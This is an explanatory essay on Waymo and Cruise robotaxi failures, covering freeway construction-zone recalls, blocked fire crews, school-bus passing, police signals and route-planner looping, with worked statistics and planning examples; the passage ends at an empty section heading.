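NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo robotaxis driving into freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19, when the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. None of the 13 cases led to a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

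Waymo says the cars in Phoenix entered because they did not recognise the closure signs. It is less definite about the Bay Area, where it blames the software for "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", for failing to recognise the construction zone, or for both. A passenger's account makes both seem likely for at least one car. Elliot Slade was riding on Highway 101 with his fiancé when the taxi "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", he told The Washington Times (2026). In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade says that it first tried to move into other lanes and then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting at the Waymo to stop, before the taxi left the freeway by an exit.

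The explanation about priorities fits the trouble at the merge, where the software may have treated the merging cars as the main danger and the closed lane as a way out. It does not explain the acceleration as well, because a driver who knowingly swerved into roadworks to avoid a crash would slow down once past the cones. The car sped up as if it had found an open lane, so the software probably did not recognise the roadworks even from inside them. Slade is one frightened witness and the logs are not public, but his account fits the repair Waymo chose.

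That repair addressed both faults. In the first version of the filing, sent to NHTSA on June 17, Waymo promised only unspecified improvements, but it described them in the amended version of July 2. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Slowing down can limit the harm after the software has already made the wrong choice. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car inside a zone, and changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance. It began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

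Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that highway agencies already feed construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Better use of this data should help with planned closures like those in Phoenix. It won't help when a crew starts an hour early or closes an extra lane, and the car then has to recognize the closure from the cones alone.

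The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* says that Waymos drove past flashing lights, signs and cones. In Denver, by contrast, a man can trap a Waymo by putting cones around it. The difference may come from speed and traffic. A taxi already stopped on a city street loses little by staying there, while one in fast traffic has to balance avoiding the cones against avoiding everything moving around it.

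### New entries after the repair

The June software did not end the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a later recall notice that lists at least eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The word "exposure" suggests that the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures, perhaps through routing, than to improve how they interpret cones. Three more Waymos then entered lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates those entries to November 9.

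California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, gives a different date for what may be the same event. It told the Associated Press that three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on November 5 (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). If the DMV and Waymo mean the same three cars, one of them has the date wrong, and an entry on November 5 would not be evidence about whether the update installed on November 6 worked. They may instead mean separate events, with the Burlingame cars among the first eight. Waymo would have little reason to date a failure after its own update if it had happened before it, so the later date for the last three entries is probably right.

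On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working and one car's attempt to pass a highway patrol traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV also objected that earlier restrictions and corrective actions had not prevented these incidents.

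Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. On November 19 it filed the recall, which covers 4,488 cars. Waymo attributed the entries to unusual circumstances and said it was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It again reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, the only remedy in place was staying off freeways, much as it had been staying away from likely floods in April.

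### One bug or a class of errors

A bug is a specific fault in a program. Programmers can usually reproduce the failure it causes, correct the fault and run the same scene again to check the fix. A class of errors is a group of different scenes that lead to the same bad outcome, possibly for different reasons, so a repair may work perfectly on the recorded scenes and fail on others.

The cars' entries into closed freeway lanes look like a class of related failures. The cars missed ramp signs in Phoenix and drove between cones in the Bay Area, and Waymo named two faults in June. The November defect, as Wilkins quotes it, again combines "improperly recognizing" closed lanes with "failing to avoid" them. A single defective part is an unlikely cause, because the June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations.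 Fleet growth does not explain the November defect either. The number of recalled cars rose by 16 percent between the two recalls, but a larger fleet would not have brought back a fault that the June software had removed.

Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking, to estimate how much of a class of failures they have yet to see. It divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose Waymo had records of its cars entering 20 separate closures, five of which had a layout that appeared only once. The chance that the next failure would involve a new layout is then about 5/20, or 25 percent, so a repair that worked on every recorded layout would still leave about a quarter of the original failure rate. If all 20 failures had come from one bug, the estimate would be zero. Waymo could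 calculate this from its logs, but outsiders can't, because the filings don't describe each closure.

The timing is rougher evidence. The 13 spring entries fell on only three days in a 38-day period, or about one day in 13. If such days came at random at that rate, there would be about an even chance of nine days passing without an entry, so a short quiet spell after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. The later count starts on October 1, which is 98 days after Waymo began returning to freeways. If there were really no entries in that time, the probability of that happening by chance would be below one in 1,000. The June software may have worked on the layouts it was built for until the cars met others in October. But Waymo may have only started its count in October, and the amount of roadwork and freeway driving also changes over the year. A later software release could also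 have undone part of the June repair, which would make the case more like a single bug that came back.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan is optimistic about this kind of problem and argues that driving depends on social understanding as well as rules, so Waymo will have to solve unusual situations as its cars meet them, "recall by recall". This approach has probably worked for the poles in the Phoenix alley. Closed lanes have been harder to fix. Waymo met the problem in April, released a repair in June and had the same kind of failure again in the autumn. Learning from each case works only if the cars can then handle closures that look different, and so far they have not done this well enough.

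*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the state allows them back on freeways. The DMV has given no timeline. Gathering the evidence could take a lot of driving. By a standard statistical rule, n trials without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 reasonably independent encounters without an entry. Seven taxis passing the same row of cones on one night would count for little more than one encounter. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and it can run many more encounters in simulation, but simulated tests cover only the kinds of closure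 that its engineers have recorded or thought of.

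## Emergency scenes, school buses and people directing traffic

Road crews usually set out cones and signs before they start work, but firefighters don't have time to. They stop an engine in the middle of the street and run hoses across the road, and drivers have to work out from the scene, or from someone shouting at them, where they can still go. In San Francisco, Cruise and Waymo cars got this wrong so often in 2022 and 2023 that the fire department made a special form for reporting these incidents.

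### What San Francisco's firefighters logged

San Francisco Fire Department crews first reported robotaxi incidents on a general form for unusual events. The department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports run from April 2022 to August 2023 and describe more than 60 separate incidents, only three of them from 2022. In June 2023 the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). Counts from early August of that year differ slightly. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides that city officials showed to the state's utilities regulator, gives about 50 incidents for 2023, while SFist (2023) gives 55.

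The rise was partly because the companies were putting more cars on the road and partly because firefighters became more diligent about reporting incidents. In April 2023 a senior officer wrote on one report that crews were probably leaving many incidents out, and ordered battalion chiefs to make sure crews reported them.

The earliest reported incident happened at 4:06 a.m. on April 5, 2022. Engine 12 was driving east on 17th Street with lights and siren when it came up behind a garbage truck whose driver was out collecting bins. The engine could have gone around, but an empty Cruise car arrived from the other direction and stopped beside the truck. Nobody could pass until the garbage collector ran back and moved his truck. If the Cruise car had stopped a few car lengths further back, it would not have delayed the engine. The engine was on its way to a three-alarm fire, according to *Protest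 of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023), a filing by the city's transport agency, SFMTA.

Driverless cars also drove over fire hoses and stopped on them. In June 2022 one stopped in front of pressurised hoses, then accelerated to 10 to 15 miles per hour and drove over them. In January 2023 a Cruise car pulled in between a fire engine and the crew putting out a fire on the sidewalk, and stopped on their hose. An officer reached a Cruise employee through the car's intercom, and it took another five minutes to move the car. That May, another Cruise car ran over hoses outside Station 2 and, by one chief's estimate, did several thousand dollars of damage to the fittings.

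Waymo cars blocked the same fire station twice in one week. On June 5, 2023, the crew had a call about a patient who was short of breath, but a Waymo was blocking the engine bay. Its passenger got out and walked away. An officer climbed in and spoke to a Waymo employee, whom the report describes as flustered, and more than two minutes passed before the car moved. Two days later, another Waymo stopped at the station door during another medical call. It took over eight minutes to get the car into manual mode, and the fire engine never went to the call.

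A Cruise car probably took the worst position when it stopped in the middle of Post Street with its hazard lights on at about 3:50 a.m. on July 14, 2023. Fire was coming out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied apartment building, and the car blocked both places from which Truck 5 could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds and then drove to the far side of the street, after which the Cruise car left. Nicholson and colleagues warn that a fire can double in size in one minute, so half a minute could make it about 40 percent larger. The crew also lost the use of the ladder, which may have mattered more than the delay.

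### Waiting for each other

The car on Post Street drove off once the truck had given way. Similarly, a driverless car stopped in front of Engine 36's station in May 2023 and left only after the engine had backed inside again.

A likely cause is the way the cars yielded. California law requires drivers to give way to an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on, which they normally do by pulling over and stopping. If the software keeps a car stationary for as long as it detects flashing lights nearby, a car blocking a fire engine won't move while the engine waits behind it with its lights on. Programmers call this a deadlock, where each side waits for the other to act first.

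Firefighters in effect tested this idea by switching off their lights. On August 21, 2023, a Cruise car was blocking Truck 12 inside its station. The crew turned off all the lights, and the car eventually drove away. An engine crew on Interstate 280 did the same for a Waymo that had stopped on the freeway. At a crash on August 6, a police officer turned off the warning lights and moved the patrol car protecting the scene so that a Cruise car could make its turn. Turning off the lights did not always work. On August 11, Truck 12 had tried it with another Cruise car, which didn't move, and the truck had to drive over a row of construction cones to get past. A deadlock therefore explains at most some of these cases.

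Flashing lights can mean "stay where you are" or "get out of the way", and people at the scene usually show which with hand signals, but these did not work well either. In April 2023 an officer waved his arms to send a Cruise car around a fire engine. The car rolled forward until it was about six feet from the engine's tailboard, where it was more in the way than before. After a house explosion that February, a policeman stood in front of a Waymo that was trying to drive over a hose and shouted "You stay!", SFist reported. He also lit a road flare, but the car did not stop. According to Mission Local, the police eventually got the car into park in the middle of the intersection, and the officer told his colleagues that it now served as a barricade.

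A human driver can settle all of this with a few seconds of eye contact, but with a robotaxi somebody had to reach a remote worker, explain the scene and wait. Nicholson and colleagues point out that an officer directing traffic cannot safely leave the intersection to discuss a single car, and that both companies blamed errors by remote staff for some of the incidents they had reviewed. In one case a ladder truck met a Waymo on a street with room for one vehicle. The truck's officer told the remote worker to put the car in the driveway next to it. The worker said he understood, but the car did not move, so the truck backed out and took another street.

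Firefighters improvised ways to keep the cars still. One crew used wheel chocks to stop a Cruise car that was creeping towards their hoses. Another tried this on a Waymo, which drove over the chock, made a U-turn and left. At Station 5, on July 28, 2023, a crew put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car, a few weeks after activists had made the method famous. A Cruise employee suggested taking the cone off so that staff could move the car remotely, which is slight evidence that the cone held the car even when a remote worker wanted to move it. The officer left it on until somebody from Cruise arrived.

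Emergency vehicles can also legally break ordinary traffic rules, which makes their movements harder to predict. On August 17, 2023, a fire truck on its way to an emergency collided with a Cruise car, and the car's passenger went to hospital. The truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Hetzner (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's* that a Cruise executive said this had complicated the car's prediction of the truck's path. Hetzner thought this was a weak excuse, because the industry had known for years that fire engines drive this way. Cruise agreed to cut its San Francisco fleet by half while the state investigated.

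### The ambulance at Seventh and Harrison

The most serious accusation in the reports concerns the night of August 14, 2023. A vehicle had hit a pedestrian on Harrison Street, which has four lanes in one direction. A police car and a fire engine blocked the two left lanes to shield the patient. According to two reports from the ambulance crew, two Cruise cars were stopped in the two right lanes. The police tried and failed to take manual control of them. The crew had to find an officer who could move the patrol car before they could leave. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital, and both reports conclude that the delay contributed to a poor outcome.

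Cruise denied that its cars had held up the ambulance. It said that one car had left promptly and that other vehicles, including another ambulance, had driven past the other car. It also said that the ambulance had left as soon as the patient was on board.

Video could show whether there was room to pass, but it is much harder to know whether the delay affected the patient's chances. Neither report gives the length of the delay, and a note on one of them shows that the department was still trying to find out. That report blames the delay "no matter how minimal", which goes further than the evidence allows. The patient had severe injuries and the lowest possible score on the scale doctors use for coma. A minute's delay may have made no difference, although nobody can rule out that it did.

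Cruise described this stop as harmless, but the ambulance crew said it contributed to a death. Anyone sorting robotaxi failures into harmless and harmful ones has to decide which account to believe, and many of the other reports raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. That June, for example, a Waymo delayed responders on their way to a medical call by four minutes, a delay that does not appear in any crash statistics.

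### Why Waymos drove past school buses

One remedy for a deadlock is software that detects when the car is in the way and moves it. By 2025 Waymo's cars had such software for priority vehicles, such as fire engines and buses, which the cars are designed not to obstruct. That autumn the software caused Waymos to pass stopped school buses.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver switches off the lights and pulls in the arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software stopped the car but did not keep it stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains that while the car was yielding to the bus, the software determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle and should therefore proceed. The car then drove on with the arm still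 out and the lights still flashing.

The features already existed, but a software release dated August 20, 2025, brought out the behaviour by changing how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo gives no numbers, but suppose the software counts the car as being in the way once it estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the bus driver intends to move. If the release raised that estimate for a bus at a stop from 20 to 60 percent, the car would leave instead of waiting, even though the rule about being in the way had not changed.

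Engineers who tested the new prediction method by itself could easily have missed this. The method may even have been more accurate on average, since most buses that stop in traffic are about to move again. The old software already had the fault, because it didn't rank the duty to stay behind a school bus above the courtesy of clearing its path. This caused no harm as long as the two never conflicted under the old predictions.

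The first known case was on September 22, when a Waymo slowed to five miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. On October 30, the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the fix in all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall on December 2, after also considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 citations related to the behaviour, all from between September 25 and November 14.

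Some of these passes look more alarming in detail. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the pass that prompted the agency's investigation. The Waymo came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side. In Austin, the school district documented 19 illegal passes. One of the cars drove by moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo stressed in its filing that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance kept working throughout. That may be why nobody was hurt, but the law makes everyone stop because children can appear from behind a bus too late for any driver to react.

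### Whether the repair worked

Waymo assured the Austin school district in a letter that software updates were in place. The district replied that they were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five subsequent violations. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo did not finish updating its cars until November 17, so some of the early violations may have involved cars with the old software.

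The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began looking into an illegal pass of a school bus from January 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the incidents it identified took place after Waymo said it had completed the repair (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The query will also try to establish what caused the incidents. A better prediction method would not have removed the cause of at least one illegal pass, because the car was relying on a remote worker who had misread the scene.

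We can infer little about whether the problem shrank from the fact that most of the incidents came after the repair, because that period is so much longer and the agency has not published the total. If 40 percent of the incidents fell in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the installation, and 60 percent in the following year, which has about 35 school weeks, the weekly rate would have dropped by two thirds while the fleet grew. If the count covered a shorter period, or a larger share of the incidents came after the repair, the rate might not have dropped.

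Waymo responds that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the violation. The November 2025 repair seems to have removed one cause and left others, which Waymo may have fixed in the following months. If so, the school bus problem resembles the closed freeway lanes, where one repair was also not enough.

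### A raised hand and a rolling roadblock

In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for another stop that ended too early. The cars could stop correctly for a police officer's hand signal at an intersection but then fail to stay stopped, as Rivers describes. The recall followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo filed this recall on the same day as the one over closed freeway lanes, and for the same vehicles. It had finished updating the software about two weeks earlier, on November 6.

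Waymo has not explained publicly why losing sight of the officer mattered. The software may have based the instruction only on what the sensors could detect at that moment. If so, once a passing truck hid the officer, the software would have had no instruction to follow and would have treated a green light, which the officer had been overruling, as permission to go. Human drivers rarely have this problem because they remember the officer's signal when something blocks their view.

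Staying stopped is harder for software than stopping because the car's computer keeps repeating its decision, and each repetition is another chance to get it wrong. If the software reconsiders once a second and wrongly releases the car in one decision out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, a one-minute wait will end too early about six percent of the time. Engineers can make the software keep to an instruction for longer, but if it does so for too long, the car will stay stopped after the officer has left.

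At around the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 encountered the traffic break that California's DMV cited when it banned the cars from freeways. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, usually so someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police closed that gap, Rivers reports, and eventually stayed behind the roadblock, according to Torchinsky (2026) in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways*.

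Hogan, who moved to California as an adult, had never heard of a traffic break before he drove into one. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed back because it was plain that he shouldn't try to pass a police car swerving with its lights on. The Waymo's software may have classed the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle, which is normally sensible to pass. This is speculation, as Waymo has not released an account of what the software detected. If so, the software recognised the patrol car's movement but not the purpose of that movement, and a rule about flashing lights would help only if the software could also distinguish a patrol car holding traffic back from one that has pulled somebody over.

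Hogan also lists cases that no recall has dealt with yet. Someone who is not a police officer may wave a car through a red light, or an officer may send a robotaxi down a detour that leads to a freeway it is not allowed to use. Checking each order with a remote worker would guard against impostors, but it is slow.

### Training the firefighters or the cars

The companies first responded by training emergency workers to deal with the cars. By the summer of 2023 Waymo had trained 2,500 of them, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. Four former police and FBI officers ran the programme. The sessions covered how the cars react to lights and sirens, how to cut the power and how to free passengers. Waymo also set up a dedicated telephone line, a channel to 911 dispatch centres and a QR code on the car for reaching its staff quickly. Cruise offered training in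 person and by video, and updated its plan for dealing with the police at least once a year.

In slides by Nicholson and colleagues, city officials objected that each company ran separate training with no common standard, and that the content did not address the current problems. They thought it was the cars that needed better training. They wanted the companies to consult firefighters about improvements and to pay for the city's time.

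They also asked for faster geofencing. A geofence is a boundary on the digital map that the cars may not cross, and a company can draw one around a fire as soon as it hears of it. During a storm on March 21, 2023, fallen trees brought down trolley wires along Clay Street, and firefighters closed a block with caution tape and signboards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a wire on their roofs, dragged it for half a block and went through the tape at the other end before the tension stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power, which made this far less dangerous. A geofence would have kept both cars out even though their software failed to recognise the tape. But the company has to draw it in time, and a fire crew can close a street within a minute of arriving. The city suggested using its public emergency alerts and its data feed of street closures to draw geofences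 faster. The feed covers planned closures, so it would not have helped with the fallen trees.

There is some evidence that manual control got easier. In April 2023 a Waymo employee refused to let a firefighter who was already in the driver's seat move a car blocking a narrow street. On August 5, at a car fire near the Legion of Honor museum, another Waymo stopped between the burning car and the engine. Firefighters got in, put it into manual mode and drove it away. Waymo's staff took 25 minutes to respond, so this probably saved a lot of time. Nine days later the police could not do the same with the Cruise cars on Harrison Street.

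These are single cases, so they can't show whether the training and the telephone lines worked. That would require data on how often the cars met emergency crews and how long each encounter delayed the crews, before and after the changes. In 2023 California's regulators did not collect such data, and the companies did not disclose how many of their cars' stops had impeded emergency crews. The city's list of requests from that August allows a rough check on the software. One request was for a timely response to people directing traffic by hand, and more than three years later Waymo recalled its whole fleet over the same problem.

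## Cars that circle without reaching their destination

On December 9, 2024, Mike Johns was in a Waymo on his way to the Phoenix airport when the car began driving in circles around a parking lot. It made about eight loops without hitting anything, then left the lot and took him to the airport.

Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant from the Los Angeles area, filmed part of the ride. Bacon reported in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* that Johns first thought someone was pranking him, and that he was starting to feel dizzy by the fourth loop. He had not called for help, but a Waymo support agent spoke to him through the car's speakers because she had received a notification that the car "might be experiencing some routing issue". She said she could not control the car, told him to use the Waymo app, and said she was trying to get the car to pull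 over. Two screens in the car displayed a message that it was "finding a spot".

Johns later told Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, "This problem is between you and the car, not my phone." The agent avoided some of his questions, and he suspected that she was a bot. Waymo replied that trained people staff its rider support, according to The Star's *Tech worker says his self-driving Waymo kept going round in circles* (2025).

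### Conflicting accounts of the ride

Johns caught his flight, although some reports still say he missed it. His LinkedIn post originally said "now missed my flight", and he later changed it to say that he almost had. *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) includes a correction, but a syndicated copy, *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (Wiley, 2025), does not.

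Accounts differ on who ended the loop. Waymo said its support team stopped the circling, and Perez and Fioresi, in *Man nearly misses flight as self-driving Waymo taxi drives around parking lot*, also credit the support agent. But KTRK-TV's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) reports that Johns "figured out a fix" himself. Both could be true if he did something in the app that the agent had suggested.

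The reports also disagree about where this happened. ABC15's *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor* puts the car at a roundabout in a Scottsdale parking lot, while FOX LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* puts it in a lot at the airport. Johns suspected that the airport's layout caused the circling, which makes little sense if he was still in Scottsdale.

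Waymo said the delay lasted just over five minutes, and Johns said five to seven, so each loop took roughly 40 to 50 seconds. Waymo said a later software update addressed the problem. According to Bacon, this was a regularly scheduled update, whereas Waymo fixed the school bus fault outside its normal schedule, so the company probably saw the looping as less urgent. Waymo has not published the cause of the looping.

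### How a route planner can loop

A route planner can send a car in circles even when each of its decisions is reasonable, though this may not be what happened to Johns.

A route planner treats the streets as a network, gives each stretch a value, such as expected driving time, and looks for the route with the lowest total. But a turn on that route may be unexpectedly blocked. *Learning in Real-Time Search* (Bulitko and Lee, 2011) describes a simple solution from robotics. The robot treats everything it hasn't yet detected as clear and follows the best path until something blocks it. It then records the obstacle and plans again from where it is.

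This works well if the record lasts. But most blocked turns clear within seconds, when a van finishes reversing or a pedestrian reaches the kerb. Engineers therefore have a good reason to let the record expire, but doing so can start a loop.

A hypothetical parking lot has a one-way loop with two exits, north and south. Driving from either exit to the other takes 20 seconds. The destination is 60 seconds from the north exit and 90 seconds from the south exit. The south exit is open, but at the north exit the software's safety check rejects the turn every time, perhaps because the gap looks too narrow. Each rejection adds a 100-second penalty to the route through the north exit, which the software removes once the exit is out of sight.

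| Position of the car | Cost via north exit | Cost via south exit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the north exit | 60 s | 110 s | Leave by the north exit |
| At the north exit, turn rejected | 160 s | 110 s | Drive on to the south exit |
| At the south exit, penalty removed | 80 s | 90 s | Drive on to the north exit |

After the third row, the car is back where it was in the first. It passes an open exit on every loop because the other exit always looks ten seconds quicker from there. Each choice is right given the numbers in its row, but the car drives a 40-second loop each time it tries to save ten seconds. With these invented figures, eight loops take five minutes and 20 seconds.

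### Ways to break the loop

The most direct remedy is for the software to record failed attempts. If the 100-second penalty lasted five minutes, the route through the north exit would count as 180 seconds when the car reached the south exit, and the car would leave there. Even a small penalty is enough if it accumulates. Suppose the software permanently adds four seconds to the route through the north exit after each rejection. After the third rejection, that route counts as 92 seconds from the south exit, so the car takes the 90-second route through the south exit instead.

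Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved in 1988 that a planner with this kind of memory can't loop forever. The planner in his paper *Real-Time Heuristic Search* stores an estimated distance to the destination for each place it visits and updates that estimate as it leaves. If the robot circled forever, each trip around would raise the lowest estimate on the loop, so all the estimates on it would grow without limit. Eventually a road leading away would have a lower estimate, and the robot would take it. The proof requires that the map is finite, that every move has a positive length, and that the robot can reach the destination from anywhere on the map.

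Korf's result guarantees only that the robot leaves eventually. If the parking lot software added one second per rejection instead of four, the car would need about ten loops to get out, so eight loops don't prove that a car has no memory of its failures. Researchers call this looping "scrubbing" because the robot goes back and forth over a small area while its stored costs slowly rise (*Search-Space Characterization for Real-time Heuristic Search*, 2013). A large penalty gets the car out sooner, but it also rules out an exit that a van blocked for only a moment. Bulitko and Lee avoid this problem by assuming that the surroundings don't change, which is rarely true of a parking lot.

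Engineers can also add a penalty for switching, so that the car keeps its current plan unless a new one saves more than, say, 15 seconds. At the north exit, changing to the south exit saves 50 seconds, so the car switches. At the south exit, going back would save only ten seconds, so the car leaves on its first pass. With the penalty, the car sometimes keeps a slightly slower route. The penalty also doesn't help if the software rejects both exits.

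A limit on repeats works whatever the cause of the circling. When the car passes the same spot for the third time, it could stop somewhere safe and alert a remote worker. Stopping is better than circling only if the worker can then resolve the problem.

To apply a limit like this, the software needs a measure of progress, and a poor measure will miss the loop. Nav2, a free navigation program for robots, has a component that is meant to make sure the robot is "actually progressing towards a goal", according to its documentation, ROS's *Class SimpleProgressChecker*. But by default, the code in Nav2's *simple_progress_checker.cpp* checks only whether the robot has moved more than half a metre in the last ten seconds. A robot circling a parking lot would keep passing this test. The test can also fail a slow robot that is heading straight for its goal, as a user found in ninamwa (2020), *Configuring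 the progress checker in Navigation2*.

Waymo's software is far more complex, but the rescue requests cancelled during the 2021 stall in Chandler suggest that it similarly treated movement as progress.

A better test would track the shortest remaining travel time the car has reached so far. In the parking lot example, that minimum never falls below 60 seconds. An alarm set for two minutes without a new low would go off after about three loops. It would also go off in many traffic jams, so engineers would have to combine it with a check for repeated positions.

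Waymo evidently had some test of this kind in 2024, since a notification prompted the support agent to contact Johns. Philip Koopman has criticised the cars for often failing to detect when they are in trouble, but that doesn't fit this ride very well. The system detected the problem, though neither the software nor the agent could end it quickly.

### The dead end on 15th Avenue

In the autumn of 2021, residents of a short dead-end block in San Francisco's Richmond District kept seeing Waymos drive in, turn around and leave. The block is at the top of 15th Avenue, just above Lake Street, and ends at a gate to the Presidio, a large park. SFist (2021) joked that the cars were being trained in three-point turns. Jennifer King, who lived there, told reporters that up to 50 came on some days, "literally every five minutes". Fifty cars at that rate would take just over four hours, so they probably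 came in bursts.

Waymo attributed the turns to the city's Slow Streets programme, which discourages through traffic on certain residential streets, including Lake Street. A spokesperson told NPR (2021) that cars heading north on 15th Avenue had to make a U-turn because of the signs on Lake, and were obeying "the same road rules that any car is required to follow".

That explains why the cars turned around, but not why so many drove up 15th Avenue. Broke-Ass Stuart's *Self-Driving Cars Getting Stuck In The Richmond* suggested a map error, since 15th Avenue appeared on Google Maps to continue into the Presidio. But Waymo makes its own detailed maps. A neighbour quoted in CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* said the visits had been going on for six to eight weeks or more, and the company would probably have corrected a simple map error by then.

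Another resident complained on Twitter that Waymo was sending more than 30 cars a day along a "test route" across Lake Street. That explanation fits the other evidence better. The cars had employees at the wheel, who told neighbours that the car was programmed and they were just doing their job. If it was a test route, the software was carrying out its instructions. The result looked absurd to people who saw 50 cars do the same thing, but an engineer looking at one car's log would have found a legal trip with a tidy turn at the end.

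### Empty Waymos in Atlanta

In the spring of 2026, empty Waymos did something similar on Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta. Residents told WSB-TV that they had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, and that large groups had begun to appear in the last couple of weeks, usually early in the morning. One neighbour counted about 50 between six and seven o'clock. That count is hard to check, but video shows more than a dozen cars driving in, going around the cul-de-sac and leaving. Nobody had ordered these cars, whereas Riley Walz needed 50 people to order the 50 Waymos he sent to a dead end in San Francisco.

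One resident put a sign shaped like a child in the road to keep the cars out. The sign worked, but eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn around. At one car every 72 seconds, eight would arrive in under ten minutes, so to prevent the jam, a warning from the first car would have had to reach the others quickly.

Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand, but it did not explain why they went to Battleview Drive (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*). *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had "already worked with our fleet partner to address this routing behavior".

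This case falls somewhere between a failure and an odd instruction. Sending empty cars towards likely passengers is sensible, and human taxi drivers do it too. But Waymo presumably didn't intend to send dozens of cars in and out of a cul-de-sac, and it changed the routing after residents complained. *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that residents of the Westchester neighbourhood also complained that June, about Waymos parking on their blocks at all hours.

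One possible cause is that the cars selected their destinations independently and all selected the same one. If the cul-de-sac ranked even slightly above the alternatives, because a car can turn there without reversing, every empty car nearby would go there. Ranking a street lower as more Waymos gather on it would spread them out. Each car could have been working normally on its own, as could the Waymos that honked at each other in a depot at night.

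### What a human driver would notice

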